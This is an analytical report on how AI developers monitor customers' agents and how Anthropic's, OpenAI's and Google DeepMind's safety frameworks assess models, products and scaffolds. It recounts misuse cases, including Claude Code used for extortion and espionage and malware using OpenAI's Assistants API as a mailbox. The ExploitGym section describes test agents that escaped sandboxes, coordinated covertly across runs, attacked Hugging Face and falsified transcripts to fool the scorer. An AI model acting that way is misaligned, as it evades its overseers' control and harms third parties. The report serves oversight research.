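Anthropic's researchers also had "no reliable way" to group separate API requests into sessions, so they analysed each action by itself. Claude could often see a job's earlier steps in the request, but not what the agent did next. If the wholesaler's agent sent Harbour Cafe a polite reminder and, ten requests later, emailed the full list of debtors to a stranger, a sample containing only the reminder would show nothing wrong.

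Matching requests by their shared history works for a simple loop but is harder when a scaffold summarises old messages or hands work to subagents with fresh prompts. Anthropic called for research across the industry on ways to link requests while preserving privacy.

Anthropic could link requests from Claude Code, its own product, and so measure things that happen over time. For example, it measured the length of a turn, which is the time Claude works before it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thought better models were not the only cause.

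Data on whole sessions also let the researchers study how people supervise an agent as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that both interruption rates are low, with even experienced users leaving more than 90% of turns alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic could not have studied these changes with its API data, which didn't let it measure how long a person had been using an agent.

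Four months later, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used the same advantage on a larger scale, analysing about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, again through the privacy-preserving tool. Claude read each transcript and chose the kind of work that best described it. This time the researchers could compare Claude's classifications with the harness's automatic records, such as whether a session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions Claude classified as writing or changing code had recorded code changes. For API calls, Anthropic had no comparable record of what an action did.

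The June study excluded non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person typing prompts, although this was a substantial share of activity. It therefore provides the least evidence about agents that run with little supervision. The study also showed that sessions can reveal personal information, since Claude inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of them from clues such as file names, vocabulary and references to legal or clinical documents.

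Managed Agents, which Anthropic opened between the two studies, solves the linking problem only for customers who let Anthropic run the agent loop. Most of the customers the February study could not follow had written their own loops.

### Crimes committed with Claude Code

Anthropic's separate Threat Intelligence team investigates serious misuse and can ban the accounts involved. The company's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a range of cases and gives the source of the discovery for some of them.

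| Activity | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion with Claude Code, at potentially 17 or more organisations within a month | People on the team went looking ("ad hoc threat hunting") |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure in Vietnam, over nine months | The same |
| North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false identities | Public reporting, then information that other organisations shared privately |
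| A North Korean group known for hiding malware in fake job interviews | Automated checks on new accounts |
| A Russian-speaking programmer who developed malware | Clio |

The extortion case is the most relevant to in-house agent tools. The criminal used Claude Code to break into networks, and to take and sort data. He or she also used it to help decide how much money to demand, sometimes more than $500,000, and to write the ransom notes. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal had put standing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, along with a cover story about authorised security testing.

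Anthropic illustrates the case with simulated versions of that file and of the summary that Claude Code writes during a long session, so its investigators must have had a good view of the campaign's structure. The in-house harness probably made the pieces easier to recognise, but it didn't alert Anthropic to the campaign. Anthropic attributes the discovery of "the first case", apparently this one, to threat hunting. After banning the accounts, it began to build a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method so that its standard enforcement system would catch similar behaviour, which suggests that the system had not caught this case.

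The Vietnamese case suggests that such activity can last for nine months. The attacker, whom Anthropic believes to be Chinese, used Claude in nearly every stage of the attacks and appears to have compromised telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic didn't publish the date of discovery, so it's unclear how many of those months passed before anybody noticed.

Automated checks did better with the fake-interview group. On 22 October 2024 the group created four accounts. Anthropic's systems immediately banned two, and the group abandoned the others without entering a prompt. The checks worked because the group had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported, and they would have worked equally well if Anthropic had sold only a stateless API.

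How Clio found the malware programmer is harder to explain, because the tool's published results leave out anything that only a few customers do. Anthropic presumably can trace a suspicious pattern to an account when enforcing its rules, since it knew that this person had used its chatbot, its API and Claude Code. Speed was also a problem, because samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code. A daily review could find such a person, but probably not before the malware was in circulation.

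In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after that report, Anthropic noticed what turned out to be a larger campaign, which it described on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded with some of them. According to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the Chinese state backed the group and the AI did up to 90% of the intrusion work.

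Anthropic credits the investigation to its Threat Intelligence team and describes the first sign as "suspicious activity". That could mean an alert from one of the detection methods it had begun to build after the extortion case, a pattern in Claude Code's records, or another successful hunt. Anthropic banned the accounts after some of the break-ins had succeeded, so the monitoring limited the campaign but did not prevent it. The company also added defences to flag similar attacks.

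Anthropic's misuse reports don't show what share of misuse the company detects, because they include only the cases it found and chose to publish. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, links the September 2026 report to 37 of Anthropic's codes for threat groups. The increase over earlier reports could reflect more crime, better detection or a larger team.

### Malware with a mailbox at OpenAI

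In another 2025 case, attackers used the hosted storage in OpenAI's Assistants API but hardly used a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes the malware, which the company's incident responders found in July and reported publicly in November. They had been called in to an organisation where intruders had kept access for several months, apparently to spy on it.

Attackers usually set up their own server to send orders to malware and receive the results, and defenders can find and block that server. These attackers opened an OpenAI account instead and stored their orders there as messages. The malware fetched a message, ran the order on the victim's machine and posted the result back as another message. Both sides encrypted their messages. All of this traffic from the victim's network went to a legitimate, widely used service.

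This exchange relied on state stored on the server, so the attackers could not have run it through the 2023 chat API. Microsoft stresses that the attackers misused features that worked as designed and did not find a flaw in the API.

Microsoft found the malware by examining the victim's computers. Its investigators came across programming tools that were loading unusual libraries, searched for similar cases and eventually found the component that contacted OpenAI. OpenAI identified and disabled an API key and the account behind it only after Microsoft shared its findings. A joint review found that the account had not used OpenAI's models or services beyond limited API calls.

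OpenAI held all of these messages on its own servers, but a system that checks prompts and replies for harmful content had little to detect, because the messages were unreadable and the malware didn't need a model's answer. A check on behaviour might have worked better, such as looking for accounts that keep creating stored messages but almost never run a model, though it would also flag some programmers who are still testing their software. Microsoft advises other organisations to search for programs on their computers that connect to OpenAI's API. Finding an unexpected program this way is a good clue that is available only to the victim.

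### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents responsible had come from one of its own internal tests, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox meant to keep it apart from the other agents and off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and got from there to the internet. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message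 board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had signs of trouble well before 11 July and connected the attack to its own agents a week after it ended.

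| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access | The report describes no action, and agents were still using a board in late June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
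| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store, where responders found an intruder with administrator rights | Rebuilt the store, removed some of the agents' access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store | Began an investigation, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
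| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service | Contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation |

Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the intrusion itself. As with the Assistants API malware, the organisation under attack had better evidence than the company whose servers the attackers were using. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and did not concern Hugging Face.

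OpenAI had far more information about these agents than any model developer has about a customer's agents. It ran the models, the agent loops and the sandboxes, knew which test each agent belonged to, and could read the agents' reasoning. But its monitoring of that reasoning had focused more on staff use of coding agents than on research runs. The early warnings came from ordinary security tools, which reported scans, an outage and odd account activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a failure both to notice the signs and to act on them.

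The failure to act is more troubling. Responders already knew about the message board by 27 June, yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. More detailed logs wouldn't have helped with that. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false.

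OpenAI also claims that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have caught the early activity and called the security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this claim. It is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied, and the company says hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour.

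The incident also shows a limit of monitoring one session at a time. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. Someone who read only a later agent's transcript would have seen it use a credential, but not where the credential came from. Anthropic had asked in February for ways to group requests into sessions. OpenAI already had separate, complete sessions, but the attack was spread across hundreds of them.

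Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents tried to alter the record of their own actions, expecting the automated scorer to read it. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations worked from different evidence, and METR had not read OpenAI's report before publishing its own. OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find solutions to the test, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

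OpenAI might still catch a similar attack by a customer. It had switched off its usual cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities, and it says those classifiers would have flagged the activity. In preliminary experiments, the review system it offers with Codex also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. But these safeguards work on what passes through OpenAI's servers, and customers who write their own agent loop don't have to use the Codex review system.

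METR had unusually good access for an outsider. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's response to the incident, so the only public account of why the 27 June alert didn't stop the test comes from OpenAI.

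## What the safety frameworks assessed: models, products or customers' agents

Model developers monitor usage after customers start using a model. Their safety frameworks apply earlier, when a company tests whether a new model could help cause a disaster and decides what protection it needs. The frameworks concern only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion sometimes demanded more than $500,000, which is far below that threshold.

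An agent is a model plus the code around it, so a company that wants to know what agents could do has four possible things to test.

| What the company tests | What that would mean for the invoice agent | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Ask it to write a reminder, or a plan for finding late buyers | What it could do with tools |
| The model with a strong scaffold | Give it a loop, tools and plenty of attempts, and see whether it can find and email every debtor unaided | Whether a real product would stop it |
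| The model developer's own agent product | Run the job in ChatGPT or Claude Code, with the product's permission checks switched on | What customers build for themselves |
| The customer's agent | Try out the wholesaler's program, with its database, its approval step and its clerk | Every other customer's agent |

Only a test of the wholesaler's program could show whether the clerk reads the emails before approving them. But a model developer can't test thousands of customers' agents before it releases a model, and most of those agents don't exist yet.

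### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months after OpenAI introduced function calling. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

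Anthropic counted what a model could do "either immediately, or with additional post-training techniques" that cost less than 1% as much as its training. These techniques included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering, so from the start Anthropic was assessing a model with a strong scaffold. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this covered any capability that could be added for less than $1 million, a limit far above what the wholesaler would spend on its invoice agent.

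Anthropic also promised to repeat its tests every three months, to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. It would repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute too, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If it found that it had underestimated the capabilities of a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

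In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 1% figure and extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) instead tells testers to consider what a realistic attacker could add to the model, including "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". They test versions of the model without safety training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

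Version 2.2 also has a clause on "third-party environments", which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standards even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The clause was probably written for companies such as Amazon that run Claude on their own cloud, not for the wholesaler's agent. It appears in both the rules against misuse and the rules against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a wholesaler that calls the API never holds the weights.

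Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These cover "all publicly deployed models" and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy no longer specifies which scaffolds testers should use or includes the clause on third-party environments.

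| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic assesses | A model plus techniques costing under 1% of its training | A model plus what a realistic attacker could add | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
| Better scaffolds after release | New tests every three months | A full assessment after six months | A Risk Report every three to six months |
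| Partners that run the model | Contracts must bind them to the same or similar safeguards | Anthropic documents how its models meet the standards there | No specific clause, though an officer reviews major contracts |
| Customers' prompts and replies | Kept for at least 30 days for ASL-3 models | "Any necessary retention of logs" | No set period |

The Risk Reports still cover Claude models that a partner runs, because those models are publicly deployed. But Anthropic no longer promises in the policy to explain how its safeguards carry over to the partner's cloud. It does promise an extra analysis between reports when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A better harness for an existing model wouldn't trigger that analysis, even if it let customers do much more.

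Anthropic's 2023 rule on keeping prompts and replies resembles the arrangement it introduced in 2026. The 2023 rule set a fixed retention period and let customers hold the records where appropriate, "e.g. in their cloud account". By 2025 Anthropic had replaced the fixed period with a general reference to necessary logs. In April 2026 it finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). In June it required thirty days of retention for its strongest models, and in November it offered customers storage in their own cloud accounts. The internal report probably influenced the June rule, although the update page doesn't connect them.

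### OpenAI's framework and Google's

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track and protect against catastrophic risks "posed by increasingly powerful models". Under the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI tests the capabilities of "in-scope models" for each "covered deployment" and requires safeguards for "covered systems". This more varied wording leaves room to assess an agent product.

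OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it sets a High threshold, which requires safeguards or tighter security, and a Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks as a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself. It can reach the one for biology if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a dangerous biological agent without human help. Testing the model alone couldn't establish whether it meets either of these conditions.

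OpenAI was less certain about what happens when agents work for a long time. The second version of its framework split up the first version's Model Autonomy category. AI self-improvement became one of the three tracked areas. Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became a Research Category, for risks that OpenAI couldn't yet define or measure well enough to track. But OpenAI said that a model with High capability in any tracked area would need a report on safeguards against its acting on its own.

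According to the framework, a model with both autonomy and hacking skills might also get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

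The findings have usually been about models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this partly on Astra's progress in agentic coding, so the tests went beyond questions and answers, but the finding applied to the model, not to a product built on it.

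European and Californian rules have led OpenAI to publish another document without changing that focus. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarises for the public how the company meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and covers risks from models that fall under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

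Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, also sets its thresholds for models. It calls them Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would instead handle this risk through rules for the model's behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. This makes sense for a risk that depends on who is persuading whom and why, but the shift from testing to monitoring leaves OpenAI more dependent on what it can learn from its customers' traffic.

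### The products that OpenAI tested separately

OpenAI had already tested its computer-use model for misuse, mistakes and severe risks before using it in Operator, its browsing agent. When it offered the model through its API in March 2025, customers could also let the model control programs on a local computer, so OpenAI carried out further safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. It updated the system card, the document that reports such tests, and added protections for customers, including checks for prompt injection and requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. It still recommended human oversight, particularly outside the browser.

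In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users, as High in biology and chemistry. The High threshold in that area is met if "the model" can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI therefore applied a threshold written for a model to a product that combined a model with tools. Under the framework, the High rating required tighter security and protection against misuse before release.

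Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a separate assessment of the Assistants API, the Agents SDK or the Claude Agent SDK. OpenAI launched the Agents SDK in the same post that described extra tests for computer use, but mentioned no tests of the SDK. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because computer use let a model act in programs it previously couldn't operate, while the Agents SDK organises calls that customers could already make. The SDK also runs other companies' models, which OpenAI can't assess on those companies' behalf.

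A kit can still change what customers do without making the model more capable. Many customers, for example, will keep the Claude Agent SDK's default of unlimited turns. A capability test wouldn't show how often agents run longer than their owners intended, or whether a shell command can get around a customer's check on email. Anthropic could study such questions by testing the SDK itself with typical settings and mistakes. The results might help the wholesaler, but they would rarely concern the very large harms the frameworks cover.

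### One test for every customer's agent

If the frameworks don't assess customers' agents one by one, the companies need another reason to consider those agents safe enough. The usual argument is that a test with the best available scaffold also covers all the weaker ones. Neither company's framework sets out this argument step by step, but their testing rules depend on something like it.

The model developer tests the model on a dangerous task with the best scaffold it can find, and shows that the model performs below the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If no customer has a scaffold that works better on that task, every customer's agent built on the model is also below that level.

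This argument is appealing because it doesn't require the model developer to know anything about its customers. It applies equally well to AutoGPT, OpenCode and the wholesaler's program, and to a customer with zero data retention whose traffic nobody can review. Because Anthropic's testers use versions of the model without safety training, the argument also covers a user who has found a way around the model's refusals. As long as a model is below the threshold, being unable to see the agent loop matters much less for these risks.

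In-house harnesses make the argument somewhat stronger. A company that tunes its own harness to each new model, as Anthropic does, can run its safety tests with that harness, so the test scaffold is less likely to lag behind those that customers use. The advantage is smaller for specialised work, because a chemist who has spent years automating a laboratory may build a better scaffold for it than anyone at Anthropic could.

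### Better scaffolds after the test

Anthropic warned in its first policy that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". To leave room for error, it designed its tests to trigger with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the real danger, and planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed figure for the margin because the science of testing couldn't support it.

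The same month, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques. One was best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best result. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This helps attackers only if they can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy with a program meant to break into a server and harder with a recipe for a chemical. Anthropic considered the risk of a serious underestimate low and began to track such gaps. But a company that missed such a simple technique could also miss a scaffold built by someone else.

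Scaffolds also improve while the model stays the same. Version 2.2 required a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. If it tested a model in May and an open project released a much better scaffold in July, customers could use that scaffold for about four months before the next scheduled assessment. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer could order an earlier one, but only if someone noticed that the new scaffold mattered.

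Anthropic tried to allow for this by asking whether the model would stay below the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It counted a technique as widely accessible if a group with moderate resources could use it without large custom systems or secret information. Anthropic also asked its testers to forecast how much better the model would do by the next round, but called these forecasts informal and said future improvements were very difficult to estimate.

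### Long runs and many agents

A small change in a scaffold can have a large effect when a job has many steps. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right 98% of the time. If any mistake ruins the attack, it succeeds in 0.98¹⁰⁰ of runs, or about 13%. Now suppose the scaffold detects each mistake and lets the same model retry the step once. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.04% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds in 0.9996¹⁰⁰ of runs, or about 96%. Real gains would be smaller, because a scaffold won't detect every mistake and a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason.

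Testers need to be confident that their scaffold recovers from errors about as well as the best one outside the company. They also have to stop a test at some point, whereas an attacker with stolen API keys can leave an agent running at the owner's expense. These difficulties may explain why OpenAI made Long-range Autonomy a Research Category.

Anthropic has also had trouble judging whether its models could do the work of a junior researcher. Version 2.2 used an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. If a model couldn't do those, Anthropic could rule out the more worrying abilities. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the research threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic also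 published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage users or Anthropic itself. As a model gets closer to a threshold, a mistake about the best scaffold is more likely to change the conclusion.

Groups of agents are even harder to assess. In 2023 Anthropic expected that it could be hard to predict what a large collection of models could do together. Testers could in principle include a group in a test as a more elaborate scaffold, but they would need to try groups of different sizes, with different ways of sharing information, and even a single large run is expensive.

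In OpenAI's July 2026 test, agents that were supposed to work alone shared messages and credentials, so the unit being assessed changed during the test. A score for each separate agent would have been a poor guide to what hundreds of them could do together. Testing large groups of capable agents may also require much better containment than OpenAI had that summer.

Some harms come only from scale. Any clerk could write one of the fraudster's fake invoices, so a model's ability to write one would not be alarming in a capability test, but an agent can write 50,000. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks does account for scale, because a model can reach it by removing bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. None of these frameworks has such a threshold for fraud, which leaves it to usage monitoring.

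### When the model is over the threshold

The argument about the best scaffold works only for models that test below the threshold. Above it, the company already accepts that some agents built on the model could be dangerous, and has to show that attackers can't easily get at the dangerous abilities. That depends on the system customers use, including its filters, access rules and the people who review alerts.

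Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to assess whether "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" could consistently get catastrophic help from any generally available system. Such an attacker would have a scaffold, which might break a forbidden project into dozens of harmless-looking questions, send them through several accounts and combine the answers on the attacker's own machine. Red teaming through a chat window could miss this. The policy did require Anthropic to map how people might misuse the deployed system, and a careful map would include attacks like this one, but these rules don't mention customers' scaffolds.

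In October 2024, Anthropic set out plans for protecting its models from attackers. Classifiers would check prompts and replies in real time, and a second, slower set would examine them afterwards, with a lightweight model scanning everything and a stronger one examining anything suspicious. Anthropic would also adjust access for different customers and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. It listed consistency across platforms as one of the problems it still had to solve. A linked record of an agent's work would help the slower checks most, because the purpose of a series of harmless-looking steps may be clear only when they are read together.

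### Checking the argument after release

Version 2.2 also required monitoring after release for models that needed ASL-3 protection. Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted level of risk, and review that evidence regularly. This monitoring therefore depended on the records Anthropic had as the model's developer.

Model developers could use the same records to check whether their test scaffold is still the best one. If customers' agents regularly finish jobs that the company's own agent couldn't finish in the tests, the company has underestimated the model. Anthropic can make this comparison for Claude Code sessions, but not reliably for customers who write their own loops, and those customers are the most likely to build something better than the test scaffold.

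*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues for looking beyond the companies' own tests, since tests before release can't fully predict later effects. One reason is that combining a system with other tools can expand what it does in unpredictable ways. The paper compares AI with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration continues to monitor after approval. If doctors report problems, the agency can add warnings or take a drug off the market.

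Stein and colleagues want governments to collect some of this information, including how far AI applications use tools such as a web browser. They expect the companies that build the applications to supply the data on tool use, because those companies see the product in use. Since the introduction of function calling, model developers have also had much of this information in the tool lists that customers send, and they could publish totals. Stein and colleagues also note obstacles, including users' privacy, the cost of independent monitoring, and the risk that some figures might help competitors or criminals.

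One threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a much higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where agents could interfere with the training of later models, and possibly later in governments. Testing a model with a better scaffold can't show whether a system meets the threshold, because the customer decides what the agent can access. The invoice agent is nowhere near the threshold, but the same model might come near it if a ministry gave it access to important systems. Unless the ministry explained what it was doing, Anthropic would have to infer this from the tools and data in the ministry's requests, if it received them at all.
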